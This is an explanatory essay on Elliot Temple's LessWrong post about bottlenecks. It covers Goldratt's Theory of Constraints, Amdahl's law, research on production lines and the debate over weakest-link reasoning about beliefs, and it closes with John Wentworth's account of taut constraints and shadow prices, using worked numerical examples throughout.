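# "Chains, Bottlenecks and Optimization": Elliot Temple's post, John Wentworth's work on constraints, and where effort to improve a system pays

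## What the post argues and where the argument comes from

*Chains, Bottlenecks and Optimization* is an essay about where effort to improve a system is most useful. Elliot Temple published it on 21 July 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He argues that when the parts of a system depend on one another, the weakest part determines the result, so work on any other part is nearly wasted. He applies this rule to factories, computer programs and, most ambitiously, beliefs. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who had already written about a related idea, commented on the post. He praised what Temple was trying to do, but said the presentation was too abstract to get the point across and asked for at least two or three concrete examples of bottlenecks in ideas.

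Temple supplied a long list of examples two days later, and on 24 July he answered other commenters in *Comment Replies for Chains, Bottlenecks and Optimization*. The reception was modest, with 14 points from readers' votes and a dozen comments, at a time when popular posts on the forum passed a hundred points.

### Goldratt's factory

Temple credits the ideas about chains and bottlenecks to Eliyahu Goldratt, an Israeli physicist who turned to management and developed the Theory of Constraints. The theory holds that very few constraints, often only one, limit what an organisation achieves at any time, and that managers should find those before they improve anything else. David Epstein tells the origin story in *Inside the Box*, in a passage that Isegoria's *Stop starting and start finishing* (2026) quotes. In the 1970s, Goldratt was studying how atoms behave in heated crystals when a friend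 asked for help with building chicken coops. He saw that moving one worker from a step with time to spare to the bottleneck could multiply the output of the whole business. Under his new schedule, some people at the other steps worked less than before.

Goldratt's best-known book, *The Goal*, is a novel about a manager trying to save a factory. Parts have to pass through a heat-treatment oven, and the oven's speed limits how much the factory can finish. Quality inspectors can check parts much faster than the oven releases them, so hiring another inspector would not increase output, but running the oven for another hour would. Goldratt measures output in money. In his MIT slides on the novel, Charles Fine defines throughput as the rate at which the system generates money through sales, so unsold parts don't count toward it.

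### The weakest link

Temple starts with a metal chain. When pulled hard enough, it breaks at its weakest link, so the other links' strengths barely affect the chain's strength, and averaging the strengths of all the links gives a bad estimate of it. The other links have excess capacity, meaning more strength than they need at the load that breaks the weakest one. Reinforcing a random link probably won't strengthen the chain.

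A production line follows the same rule, with rates in place of strengths. Suppose every item passes through three stations that can handle 10, 25 and 500 items an hour. The line produces 10 items an hour. Doubling the third station's capacity to 1,000 leaves output at 10. Raising the first station's capacity to 30 increases output only to 25, because the second station is now the slowest. In symbols, output is min(10, 25, 500) before the first station is improved and min(30, 25, 500) after, so 5 of the 20 items an hour of added capacity go unused.

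The bottleneck moves sooner when the weakest link is only slightly weaker than the next. Temple suggests that link strengths might follow a bell curve, and thinks near-ties for weakest are uncommon. With a hundred links drawn from a normal distribution, the weakest is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean and the second weakest about 2.15, so reinforcing the weakest stops strengthening the chain after roughly a third of a standard deviation. Someone who follows the rule in a long chain therefore has to keep checking which link is weakest.

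In a later post, *Principles Behind Bottlenecks*, Temple (2020) softens the rule and makes explicit that the bottleneck can move. He imagines a factory that makes its product by joining "foos" to "bars". It has more bars than foos, so extra bars are useless and the supply of foos is the bottleneck. A nicer product would help sales a little, perhaps a thousandth as much as more foos would. Once a new supplier delivers plenty of foos, the limit might become bars, workers, marketing or price. He adds that something can be important without being a bottleneck. Someone buying a cat needs it to be free of rabies, but healthy cats are easy to find, so the buyer can focus on other qualities. The rule concerns where *further* improvement is worthwhile, given that everything else already works.

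### When the parts add up

Temple's second application is to the speed of computer programs, though the chain analogy fits less well here, as he partly recognises. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, whereas the running time of a simple program is the sum of the times of its parts. If a program's three parts take 80, 15 and 5 seconds, halving the time of the longest part saves 40 seconds, while deleting the shortest saves only 5.

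Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the general relation. If a part accounts for a fraction *p* of the running time and a programmer makes that part *s* times faster, the whole program becomes faster by the factor

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Halving the time of the 80-second part (*p* = 0.8, *s* = 2) makes the program about 1.67 times faster. Removing the 5-second part (*p* = 0.05, *s* going to infinity) makes it about 1.05 times faster. Even if the 80-second part took no time at all, the program would be only five times faster, because the other 20 seconds would remain.

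So it still makes sense to look for the slow part first when times add up, but only because that part has more seconds to save. A second saved in any part shortens the total equally, so the effort each improvement takes matters in a way it does not for a chain. If deleting the 5-second part takes an afternoon and halving the 80-second part takes a month, deleting the 5-second part saves more time per hour of work. On the three-station line, no improvement to the third station is worth making, however little effort it takes. Temple's claim that a program has approximately one speed bottleneck rests on the observation that a few functions usually consume most of the time. A program with twenty parts of 5 seconds each would have no real bottleneck. He allows that software need not be uneven, though he thinks it usually is and that more balanced systems work badly.

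### Why spare capacity is necessary

Temple next argues that a system needs excess capacity because of variance, the random ups and downs in how each part performs. Suppose a system has twenty parts, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of falling short in a given week. At least one part will fall short in 88 percent of weeks. If the chance is one in a thousand, that drops to 2 percent. A system that runs steadily must therefore consist mostly of parts with enough excess capacity to do their job even in a bad week. Temple concludes, following Goldratt, that nobody should design a factory as a series of stations with equal capacity.

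A small model shows the effect. Five stations stand in a row with no room to store items between them. Each independently handles either 5 or 15 items an hour, with equal chance, so each averages 10. The line moves at the pace of the slowest station that hour, so it reaches 15 only when all five have a good hour, which happens one time in 32. Its average output is 5 + 10/32, or about 5.3 items an hour. If four of the stations could each handle 10 more items an hour, their minimum of 15 would match the fifth station's maximum, and the line would average 10.

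That nearly doubles output, which is the effect Temple has in mind. But the change added 40 items an hour of capacity as well as making the line uneven. If the same 40 are spread evenly, 8 to each station, the stations handle 13 or 23 and the line averages 13.3, better than the uneven one. This result holds generally in this model. Average output is a concave function of the capacities (each extra unit at a station helps less than the one before), so when all stations vary alike, a given total capacity yields the most output if it is divided equally.

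| Line of five stations | Total average capacity | Average output without storage | Long-run average with ample storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each handles 5 or 15 | 50 | 5.3 | about 10 |
| Four handle 15 or 25, one handles 5 or 15 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Each handles 13 or 23 | 90 | 13.3 | about 18 |

The model therefore supports spare capacity. The case for *uneven* capacity also assumes that capacity is expensive at one station and cheap at the others. A heat-treatment oven and a few inspectors fit that assumption well, but a row of identical workbenches does not.

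The last column of the table shows the other remedy for variance, which is storage space between stations. A station that is having a good hour can work ahead and leave stock for the next one to use, so a single bad hour no longer holds up the whole line. Given enough space, long-run output approaches the average rate of the slowest station. For the original five stations that is 10, the same output that 40 units of extra capacity achieved without storage. The drawback is that unfinished goods accumulate, and in a perfectly balanced line the stock tends to grow the longer the line runs. The first storage spaces help most. Conway, Maxwell and colleagues (1988), in *The Role of Work-in-Process Inventory in Serial Production Lines*, found that storage between stations raises a line's capacity "but with sharply diminishing returns".

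Goldratt's own demonstration is a game in chapters 13 and 14 of *The Goal*. James Martin, an emeritus accounting professor, summarises it as a model of a balanced plant. Scouts on a hike sit in a row, with bowls for workstations and matches for products. Each rolls a die and passes on that many matches, or all the matches in the bowl if there are fewer. The die averages 3.5, but the bowls start empty, so in the first round the last of five scouts can pass on only the lowest of the five rolls, which averages about 1.6. In later rounds the scouts can also draw on matches left in their bowls, so output climbs toward 3.5, while more and more unfinished matches pile up along the row.

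### What operations research found

Researchers have studied the balanced line since the 1960s, mostly in a version unlike Temple's. They hold the total work per item fixed and ask how to divide it among the stations, so giving one station less work means giving another more. In 1966 Frederick Hillier and Ronald Boling showed that even with the total fixed, an equal division is not always best. Castellucci and Costa (2012) recount the history in *A new look at the bowl phenomenon*. The 1966 study covered lines of at most four stations, with storage for one to four items and highly variable processing times. Output rose when the middle stations had slightly less work than the end ones. The effect is called the bowl phenomenon because the workloads form a bowl when plotted along the line.

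The lockstep model above cannot produce a bowl, because a station's position makes no difference in it. In the lines Hillier and Boling studied, each station passes an item on as soon as the next has room. A station can then be starved (it has nothing to work on) or blocked (it has finished, but the next station has no room). The first station is never starved and the last is never blocked, so a natural explanation is that the middle stations need the most margin because either can happen to them. Castellucci and Costa caution that the theory is still not fully understood.

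The gain depends heavily on conditions. Hillier and Boling (1979), in *On the Optimal Allocation of Work in Symmetrically Unbalanced Production Line Systems*, found that it grows substantially as the line gets longer, though the best amount of unevenness stays about the same. Both shrink very quickly when the line has more storage and steadier stations. Researchers then disagreed about whether the bowl helps in realistic lines at all. Two reported in 1985 that it lowered output there, and others replied that their experiments were flawed.

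Castellucci and Costa tried to settle the matter with a larger set of cases, 346 standard test problems with three to seven stations, no storage, and task times whose standard deviation was a tenth of the mean. For each problem, they simulated one arrangement that divided the work as evenly as the indivisible tasks allowed, and six bowls of increasing depth. The best bowl beat the even arrangement by a statistically significant margin in about two thirds of the problems (54 percent of the three-station lines and 74 to 84 percent of the longer ones). Picking the best of six bowls before comparing it with a single even line favours the bowl, so the true share is probably somewhat lower. In a second experiment, they kept the workloads the same but made task times at the middle stations less variable, and every line of five or more stations improved. This is closer to Temple's case, since it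 improves part of the line without taking anything from the rest.

Hillier and So (1996), in *On the robustness of the bowl phenomenon*, found that a designer who misjudges the right amount of unevenness by as much as half still gets most of the bowl's benefit.

But the benefit of unbalancing a line is small. Tom McNamara and Sabry Shaaban reported in Assembly Magazine that their best unbalanced line cut idle time by nearly 3.5 percent. It had eight stations, storage for one item between stations, and an imbalance of 2 percent. If the stations had been idle a fifth of the time, that cut would raise output by less than 1 percent. IndustryWeek's *Instability in a Production Line Can Improve Its Performance* describes almost 400 simulations of lines whose machines break down. The researchers found no statistically significant gain in output from imbalance and concluded that a balanced arrangement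 is most likely best for output.

When storage is unlimited and total work is fixed, the advantage can lie entirely with a balanced line. *Production lines*, a chapter of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology, gives an example with four stations, each busy 80 percent of the time on average. A balanced line and an uneven one with the same total work finish jobs at the same rate, but the balanced line averages 16.0 jobs in progress and the uneven one 20.5. At 90 percent busy, the figures are 36.0 and 61.9, so the gap widens as the line nears its limit.

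The nearest thing to a direct test of Goldratt's own recommendation is a simulation by Chakravorty and Atwater (1996), *A comparative study of line design approaches for serial production systems*. It compared a balanced line with one designed on Theory of Constraints principles and one on just-in-time principles, the Japanese approach that keeps stocks low, while changing the variability of the work, the breakdowns and the amount of inventory. Goldratt's design did best when variability was high, and it beat the just-in-time line when inventory was low. The just-in-time line did better with low variability or more inventory. The balanced line never did best. These results fit the table above reasonably well. Spare capacity away from the bottleneck is worth most when parts vary a lot and there is little stock to absorb the variation.

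Goldratt's advice is also in tension with itself, as Trietsch (2004) pointed out in *From the Flawed "Theory of Constraints" to Hierarchically Balancing Criticalities (HBC)*. Goldratt forbids balance, yet the fourth of his five steps for managers is to raise the capacity of the constraint. If managers repeat that step, the bottleneck catches up with the next slowest station, then both catch up with the one after, until the line is nearly balanced. In the three-station line, the gap between the two slowest stations fell from 15 to 5 after one improvement. Trietsch grants that the method often succeeds in practice, but argues that users who succeed never follow it to the letter, and that they should seek an economic balance. This matters for Temple's argument because improving the bottleneck eventually conflicts with keeping excess capacity everywhere else, unless someone decides when to stop.

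### Can anyone find the bottleneck?

A commenter called Dagon, who had given away over twenty copies of *The Goal*, raised a different objection. He wrote that real systems are mostly meshes or circuits, with uncertain capacities and alternative routes, and that it can be too complex to work out how much of a bottleneck any one part is, and under what conditions. Temple had already conceded in the post that ideas can branch like trees, but argued that a branching structure under stress still breaks somewhere first. He answered Dagon that programmers routinely find bottlenecks, and quoted a passage from Goldratt's *The Choice* that cites Newton in support of the view that a few root causes govern any system, however tangled it looks.

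The programmers are a good counterexample to a blanket claim of infeasibility. They usually measure where a program spends its time rather than calculate it, and they measure again after a fix in case the answer has changed. But testing is unusually easy in software, where a run can take seconds and cost nothing, while a factory manager may wait weeks to see what a new machine did. The appeal to Newton is weaker because it expresses faith in simplicity without giving any way to tell which systems are simple.

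A mesh like Dagon's can also lack a single weakest part, a problem that measurement does not remove. Suppose two routes, each carrying 10 items an hour, feed a final station that can handle 30. Output is 20 an hour, and extra capacity on *either* route raises it. Variance makes the weakest part harder to identify. In the balanced line of five stations, the slowest station changes from hour to hour, so an observer who measured one hour and reinforced the slowest station would often have picked one that was slow only by chance.

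## Treating ideas and evidence as chains

Temple's most ambitious application of the rule is to beliefs, and it drew most of the objections. In *Chains, Bottlenecks and Optimization*, he treats an idea as a set of connected sub-ideas that all have to work. One wrong sub-idea makes the whole idea wrong, so the idea is only as strong as its weakest part. He concludes that evidence for a part that was already good enough should not make anyone more confident in the whole.

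That conclusion conflicts with Bayesian thinking, which is common on LessWrong. Bayesians hold that people should give each belief a credence, a number from 0 to 1, and adjust it by the rules of probability whenever they learn something relevant. On that view, evidence for any uncertain part of an idea is also some evidence for the whole idea.

### When a part is good enough

A commenter asked what excess capacity could mean for ideas, since no claim can have a probability above 1. Temple answered that ideas serve purposes, and an idea has excess capacity when it does more than its purpose requires. In one of his examples, he is choosing an office chair. He weighs 150 pounds, so a chair that holds 400 pounds is no better for him than one that holds 300. A smoother seat wouldn't help either, because the bumps on the shop's chairs measure 50 or 100 micrometres and would have to reach 4,000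 to poke him. Price matters to him, so he should spend his time comparing prices.

Temple applies the same reasoning to a debate about whether evolution is driven by selfish genes, group selection (traits spread because they help the group) or Lamarckism (animals pass on changes they acquire during life). He thinks the debate should be decided by mechanism. Biologists have studied the structure of DNA and how cells copy it, but nobody has found a system that records how an animal used its body and puts the record into eggs or sperm. Group selection has no good general account of how a trait that harms its bearer would spread. Supporters of all three theories can tell a story about why spiders or giraffes look as they do, and could still tell it if giraffes were an inch taller. Temple says it would be a mistake to score the theories on how well each explains spiders.

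Both verdicts are reasonable, but neither requires a special rule about bottlenecks. The chance that the chair will hold him is close to 1 whether its limit is 300 pounds or 400, so a Bayesian would not become more confident either. To compare two of the theories, a Bayesian multiplies the odds between them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. If all three theories predict spiders equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

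The dispute is about narrower cases, where one part is still uncertain but another is more uncertain. Suppose the buyer sees a one-in-ten chance that the chair's label is wrong and an even chance that the price will exceed his budget. He then watches the chair pass a reliable test. A Bayesian would say this should make him more confident that the purchase will work out, but under Temple's rule it should not, because price was the bottleneck.

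### Backups and the weakest group

Abram Demski, a researcher who writes about rational belief, objected that Temple had considered only conjunctive cases, in which every part has to hold, and not disjunctive ones, in which one part is enough. A conjunction is at most as probable as its weakest part, whereas a disjunction is at least as probable as its strongest. Probability theory handles both and gives a more exact answer than either limit. Demski also argued from Temple's own praise of excess capacity that if an idea benefits from being more accurate than its purpose requires, a method of weighing evidence might too.

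Donald Hobson gave numerical examples of both cases. An argument with 100 independent steps, each 99 percent certain, has only about a 37 percent chance of holding. If a claim has ten independent arguments, each with an even chance of being valid, the chance that all ten fail is less than 1 in 1,000. He warned that independence is a strong condition, because someone who learned that nine of the arguments were invalid would still have to give the tenth an even chance. His real-world example was evolution, which is supported by genetics, embryology, fossils and experiments on bacteria. Anyone who discounted every fossil would still have good genetic evidence.

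The hundred-step argument is the harder case for Temple. It is more likely to fail than to hold, even though every step looks more than good enough. No step is weaker than the others, and making any one of them certain would raise the chance that the whole argument holds by less than half a percentage point. Temple's own case for excess capacity in factories uses the same arithmetic.

Temple answered in *Comment Replies for Chains, Bottlenecks and Optimization* that backups don't change his conclusion. He imagines a chain in which the first link has three spares, the second has none and the third has eight. Each link and its spares form a group, and attention should go to the weakest group. He expects the groups to differ so much that the weakest is often easy to spot. For a goal that needs A, B and at least one of C, D and E, he writes the chance of success as

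AB(1 − (1 − C)(1 − D)(1 − E)),

with a warning that it assumes the parts are independent. Nothing in this analysis, he says, stops B from being the bottleneck.

Suppose A works with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.5, and C, D and E with probability 0.6 each. The probability that C, D and E all fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so their group works with probability 0.936. The whole then works with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.936 = 0.421.

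| Part | Chance that it holds | Whole if the part gains 0.1 | Whole if the part becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.842 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.428 | 0.450 |

B is the best place to work, and C, with its two backups, hardly matters. Improving A still helps, since an extra 0.1 there adds 0.047 to the probability of the whole, more than half of the 0.084 that it adds at B. On the three-station production line, by contrast, extra capacity away from the bottleneck added nothing. In a product, a small gain in one part raises the whole by that gain times the probability of the whole divided by the probability of the part, so the benefit is inversely proportional to the part's own probability. The last column supports Temple more strongly, because making B certain would double the chance of success, while A has only 0.1 left to gain.

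The weakest-link rule therefore approximates the product. It would be exact if B could hold only when everything else did, because the whole would then have B's probability of 0.5.

Demski replied that if B is the bottleneck, the engineering answer is to add alternatives to B. In the example, adding one independent alternative with an even chance of working raises the chance that the whole works from 0.421 to 0.632. Adding a fourth, equally good option to C, D and E raises it only to 0.438. He compared this to physicists, who noticed that quantum gravity was a weak spot in their understanding and developed many competing theories of it. He wasn't sure that he and Temple disagreed here, and adding alternatives to B is a way of strengthening the weakest group.

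They differed more on how many hypotheses a person should consider. Temple worried that hypotheses are endless and that each one adds complexity. Demski thought the greater danger was having too few. He argued that a backup theory takes far fewer resources than a backup generator, and that people rarely have too many hypotheses because they have to think each one up. He first advised coming up with as many as possible, but later softened this to considering a very different hypothesis whenever an analysis feels finished.

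They also disagreed about whether disjunction is special. Temple called it conjunction with some inversions, which is correct in logic, because "C or D" means the same as "C and D are not both false". Demski answered that the two are opposites in ways that matter here. The arithmetic supports him, because an equal improvement helps most when made to the *strongest* backup. If C and D are independent and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, at least one of them holds with probability 0.72. Adding 0.1 to C raises that to 0.79, while adding it to D raises it only to 0.76.

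### Attention and belief

The post conflates the claim that people should give their attention to the bottleneck with the claim that evidence about anything else should leave their beliefs unchanged. Temple supports the first claim by pointing out that reality is almost infinitely complex, and that thinking is manageable only because most issues need little attention. This is a good reason to investigate only a few things, but it doesn't justify disregarding evidence someone already has.

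Decision theorists have a standard way to work out what is worth looking into, called the value of information. The basic principle, in the words of *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, is that "information only has value if it changes the decision". The value of learning all the relevant facts before choosing is

E[max NB(*a*, θ)] − max E[NB(*a*, θ)],

where *a* is the action, θ stands for the unknown facts, NB is the net benefit, E means the average over what the facts might be, and each maximum is over the available actions. The first term is the average result for someone who learns the facts and then chooses. The second is the average result of the best choice available now. The same subtraction gives the value of learning a single fact.

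Suppose the goal in the example above is a project that costs 3 and pays 10 if it succeeds. Its chance of success is 0.421, so going ahead is worth 4.21 − 3 = 1.21 on average. Before committing, the planner can check whether one part will hold. Half the time, the planner would learn that B will fail and save the cost of 3, so checking B is worth 1.5. Checking A is worth 0.3, because A fails one time in ten. If C fails, D and E remain, and the chance of success drops only to 0.378. The project would still be worth 0.78 on average, so the planner would go ahead either way, and checking C is worth nothing.

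These figures mostly support Temple's view on attention. Learning about B is worth five times as much as learning about A, although a test of A would still be worth buying for less than 0.3.

They don't support him on belief. Suppose the planner happens to hear that C has failed. The news doesn't change what to do today, but it lowers the chance of success from 0.421 to 0.378. If the cost of the project then rises to 4, the project would be worth 0.21 at the old chance but loses 0.22 at the new one. A planner who had refused to update on C would go ahead with a losing project. Temple allows for something similar in software, where speeding up a fast function in advance would help if it later became a bottleneck. He adds that most functions never will, which is a good reason not to do the work. But keeping track of something one has already learned usually takes much less effort than rewriting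 a function.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this point in 1967. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), his theorem says that evidence cannot reduce a rational agent's expected utility if getting and using it takes no resources. One condition is that the agent's actions don't affect how likely the states of the world are. The theorem can fail in games against other players, where extra information can leave someone worse off. Where the conditions hold, the reason to ignore evidence is that getting it and thinking about it takes attention and other resources.

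Health economists already assign probabilities to everything uncertain and then focus on what matters most. *Value of Information* sets out the general method, which uses a probability model to find where more research would most improve a decision. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* applies it to U@Uni, a programme for new university students. Resolving all the uncertainty about whether to develop and run the programme was worth £39 per person, which is the most that further evidence could be worth. Two unknowns mattered most: how much the programme increased physical activity, and how likely non-smokers were to start smoking without it. These resemble Temple's few key factors among many, and the researchers found them by calculating with all the factors.

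### From weakest links to pass or fail

Temple went further than the claim about attention. His circle had rejected degrees of support before he wrote the post. In May 2020, on a discussion list where Temple also wrote, Rosenbaum (2020) answered a study question from Temple's *Yes or No Philosophy*: "What's wrong with arguments having an amount of strength?" Rosenbaum replied that arguments are either decisive or worthless, and that believing in anything in between gives people an excuse to stop thinking about a criticism too early.

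In August 2020, Temple divided the things that affect a goal into key factors, where more is better, and dealbreakers, which people only have to avoid. In his example of buying a cat, cuteness is a key factor and rabies is a dealbreaker. He argued that a factor's importance should not determine how much attention it gets. A buyer who scored cats by importance might give 50,000 points for being free of rabies and at most 50 for cuteness, but should still do nearly all the careful comparison on cuteness. At that stage he described his method as an organised way to approximate a fuller calculation that takes everything into account, which a Bayesian could accept.

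He is less accommodating in his later essays. He writes that taking account of the exact value of every minor factor is an error, even for someone with unlimited attention, and that more excess capacity should not move a credence even from 0.8 to 0.81. He also rejects weighted scores, which convert factors such as price and cuteness into points of "goodness" and add them up. He argues that there is no sound exchange rate between dollars and cuteness, so people pick weights that give the answer they already favoured. He would instead ask whether each factor is good enough for the goal, write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and multiply the numbers, so that a single 0 makes the result 0 however good the other factors are.

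Scoring every part as 1 or 0 removes the gap between the weakest-link rule and the product, because the minimum and the product are then always equal. The gap in the worked example came from values between 0 and 1, and Temple's solution is to stop using them.

Temple's argument against weights is strongest where a factor has a threshold. Extra strength adds nothing to a concrete wall that is already much stronger than it needs to be, but a wall that is too weak collapses. A low weight for strength understates the danger of collapse, and a high weight rewards needless reinforcement. This is an argument only against *fixed* weights, however, because a score that rises steeply near the threshold and then levels off describes the wall well. Temple grants that such scoring is a large step toward his own method. He also grants that chess programs play very well by converting everything into pawns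 (a queen counts as 9.75) and adding, but he considers chess far simpler than ordinary decisions.

One reader of the pass/fail proposal objected that it would select mediocre options, with no serious flaws but nothing outstanding. Temple replied that the first question about any method is whether it works at all, and that avoiding mediocrity is secondary. His reply will satisfy only people who already agree with him that weighing doesn't work.

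Temple returned to the argument in *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, which Ghost's *Critical Fallibilism* page dates to 14 April 2026. By then the method was part of a philosophy he calls Critical Fallibilism, which builds on Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows through guesses and refutations. A decisive argument contradicts the denial of its conclusion. "McDonald's is close" is not decisive, because a person can accept it and still eat elsewhere. "Burger King is over five minutes' walk away" is decisive against Burger King for someone whose goal is to eat within five minutes' walk. Temple thinks people can convert many ordinary arguments into decisive ones by making their goals more exact, and suspects that any argument they can't convert is wrong.

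A commenter on *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms* defended weighing, writing that it adds the value of the apples to the value of the oranges, not apples to oranges. Temple replied that such conversions work only approximately and in special cases, so a general method of thinking can't depend on them. The commenter also argued that if every argument is fallible, as Temple accepts, then a decisive argument is just one that passes some threshold of likelihood, so it is still a form of weighing. Temple answered that the threshold comes from the goal. A price of $100 rules out a purchase on a $20 budget but not on a $200 one, and no likelihoods are involved. This works when the buyer knows the price, but a buyer who is unsure of it still has to decide how much certainty is enough.

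The commenter then imagined two houses that both have four bedrooms and a fifteen-minute commute, and asked why a swimming pool shouldn't decide between them. Temple said that people should be roughly indifferent among options that all work. If a more careful choice is worthwhile, they can set a more ambitious goal or, as a simple approximation, maximise one factor among the options that pass. This partly answers the complaint about mediocrity, since a sufficiently ambitious goal rules out mediocre options. But someone choosing between a house with a pool and one with a large garden has to decide which goal to make more ambitious, and that requires the comparison of values that Temple wanted to avoid. Another commenter similarly argued that when choosing a restaurant, basically all the difficulty is in clarifying the goal, and eliminating options afterwards is trivial.

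In a comment from the same period, Temple said that credences can be useful for communicating with people who believe in them, but that ideally everyone would choose between ideas for qualitative reasons. Hobson's hundred-step argument shows a difficulty with relying on qualitative grades. A step that is 99 percent certain would pass most people's standards, and multiplying a hundred passes gives a pass, yet the argument has only a 37 percent chance of holding. Temple could reply that a long argument needs a wider margin at each step. For a 95 percent chance overall, each independent step would have to be about 99.95 percent certain. But working out that margin takes the kind of probability calculation he wants the grades to replace.

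## Wentworth's account of taut and slack constraints

In January 2020, six months before Temple's post, John Wentworth published a group of LessWrong essays that describe bottlenecks in the language of economics and mathematical optimization. He puts a number on how much each constraint matters. He also uses the idea to explain how whole economies behave, whereas Temple mostly gives advice about where to focus effort.

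Wentworth's simplest example comes from a set of reasoning exercises. Chemists make aspirin from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride, and one mole of aspirin (a mole is a fixed number of molecules) takes one mole of each. Someone who starts with one mole of the acid and two of the anhydride gets one mole of aspirin if the reaction runs to completion. Another mole of acid would double the output, but more anhydride would add nothing. Wentworth calls the acid constraint taut and the anhydride constraint slack. In Temple's terms, the anhydride has excess capacity.

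Wentworth adds that the tautness of real constraints is usually a matter of degree. A reaction may stop with a little of both ingredients left, so that adding more of either yields some extra aspirin. Marginal output, the extra output from a little more of one input, then measures how taut each constraint is. Suppose the reaction makes one mole of a by-product for each mole of aspirin, and stops when multiplying the amounts of the two products gives nine times the result of multiplying the amounts of the two remaining ingredients. The starting mixture then yields 0.91 moles of aspirin. An extra mole of acid raises that to 1.50, while an extra mole of anhydride raises it only to 0.95.

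Chance can also decide which constraint is taut. In one of Wentworth's exercises, a player draws five cards each turn and has three mana to play them with. Playing a card uses one mana, and an Energy card gives back two. Wentworth asks whether the player should add another Energy card to the deck or a card that draws two more. If 2 of the 25 cards are Energy cards, the player runs out of mana with cards still in hand on 63 percent of turns, so another Energy card helps. If 8 are Energy cards, this happens on only 12 percent of turns, and the card that draws two more is the better choice.

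### The shadow price of a sheep

Medieval books show how to put a number on a constraint. Wentworth notes in *Two Kinds of Technology Change* that the parchment for a 150-page book took the skins of 12 sheep. If copying the book takes 30 days, a workshop faces two limits:

books ≤ sheep/12 and books ≤ days/30.

With 60 sheep and 90 days of copying time, the workshop has enough skins for five books but time for only three. Copying time is taut, so one more day adds 1/30 of a book, while one more sheep adds nothing. These figures are the shadow prices of a day and a sheep. With 15 sheep and unlimited copying time, the workshop can make 1.25 books, counting the unfinished one, and the shadow prices change to 1/12 of a book for a sheep and zero for a day.

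| Sheep | Copying days | Books | Gain from one more sheep | Gain from one more day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 3 | 0 | 1/30 |
| 60 | 150 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 210 | 5 | 1/12 | 0 |
| 15 | unlimited | 1.25 | 1/12 | 0 |

A slack constraint always has a shadow price of zero. In symbols, with λ for a shadow price,

λ(sheep) × (sheep − 12 × books) = 0

λ(days) × (days − 30 × books) = 0.

Each bracket holds the amount of an input that the workshop leaves unused. If the bracket is positive, the shadow price has to be zero for the product to be zero. Queen Mary University of London's *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* gives the general result, which mathematicians call complementary slackness. One further equation fixes the size of the shadow prices:

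12 × λ(sheep) + 30 × λ(days) = 1.

It means the inputs to one book are together worth exactly one book. In the workshop with 60 sheep and 90 days, 24 sheep are left over, so λ(sheep) is zero, and λ(days) must therefore be 1/30.

In *ConvexOptimizationI-Lecture09*, a Stanford University lecture, Stephen Boyd tells engineers to use shadow prices when several constraints are tight at once. They should ask for the resource with the largest shadow price if someone offers more, and give up the one with the smallest if budgets are cut. He stresses that a shadow price assumes a complete redesign after the change. An engineer who loses some power can often rearrange the rest of a circuit and do almost as well as before.

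Boyd also warns that tightening a constraint does at least as much harm as its shadow price implies, while loosening it may do less good, or none. In the workshop with 90 days, losing 30 days cuts output by one book, as the shadow price implies. Gaining 90 days should add three books at the same rate, but it adds only two because the sheep run out. At 60 sheep and 150 days, both constraints are tight. More of either input alone adds nothing, but losing some of either cuts output, so a single shadow price can't describe this case.

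### From shadow prices to market prices

Suppose a book sells for 60 shillings. The workshop that is short of time would pay up to 2 shillings for another day of copying, and has 24 skins it can't use. The workshop with only 15 sheep would pay up to 5 shillings for another sheep, so the two have a reason to trade. When many producers compete in this way, the price of each input moves toward what one more unit is worth to its users. Market prices then approximate shadow prices, and an observer can use them to see which constraints are taut across an economy.

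Wentworth's version describes where effort actually goes. A producer has no reason to pay for more of an input already in surplus, and a strong reason to pay for the one holding up production. People with money at stake will therefore tend to work on taut constraints, even if they have never heard of Goldratt.

Market prices can be a poor approximation of shadow prices. In the encyclopedia entry *Shadow Prices*, Scott Atkinson lists monopoly, distorting taxes, union rules, trade regulation and slow-moving prices among the things that can make the two differ. One of his examples is electric utilities whose regulator limits their rate of return. Capital is worth more to them than its market price, and they invest too much in it. Judging how taut a constraint is from market prices therefore requires knowing something about how freely people could trade.

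### Why movable type took so long

Wentworth's main historical case is printing, where he concludes that the limiting factor was prices rather than insight. Chinese printers were using basic presses in the ninth century, and Pi Cheng introduced movable characters between 1040 and 1050, about 400 years before Gutenberg. In Europe, parchment cost far more than the writing on it, so a cheaper way of writing would have saved buyers little. European paper production began in earnest only in the 1300s. Book prices then fell steeply, writing became the main expense, and presses with movable type followed about a century later.

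In a made-up example, the parchment for a book costs 80 shillings and the copying costs 20. A press that halves the cost of copying lowers the price of the book from 100 shillings to 90. If paper replaces the parchment at 8 shillings, the same press lowers the price from 28 to 18, a cut of more than a third.

He contrasts this with the lightbulb and the aeroplane. Both met a demand that already existed, many people had tried and failed to build them, and adoption was quick once someone succeeded. An unused technology thus comes into use either when prices shift enough to make it profitable or when someone removes a technical limit that others were already trying to overcome. He therefore advises inventors that if neither has happened, their invention will probably go unused.

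China had paper long before Europe did, but the press still didn't take over there, which is a problem for the story about paper. Wentworth answered that capital, meaning money and equipment for investment, was much scarcer relative to labour in China. This would also explain why, as he sees it, China made less use of windmills, watermills and artillery. For example, a machine might cost as much as 1,000 days of wages and save 100 days of work a year. An owner who borrows at 5 percent pays interest worth 50 days of wages a year and saves money overall. At 15 percent the interest is worth 150 days, so hiring people is cheaper. Two countries with the same knowledge can therefore differ in whether they use machines or manual work.

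Wentworth proposed comparing the market prices of labour and capital in medieval and Renaissance China and Europe as a simple test, but said he wasn't going to run it. He also had no satisfying explanation for why capital would have been scarce, though he mentioned population density and the yields of rice and wheat as possibilities.

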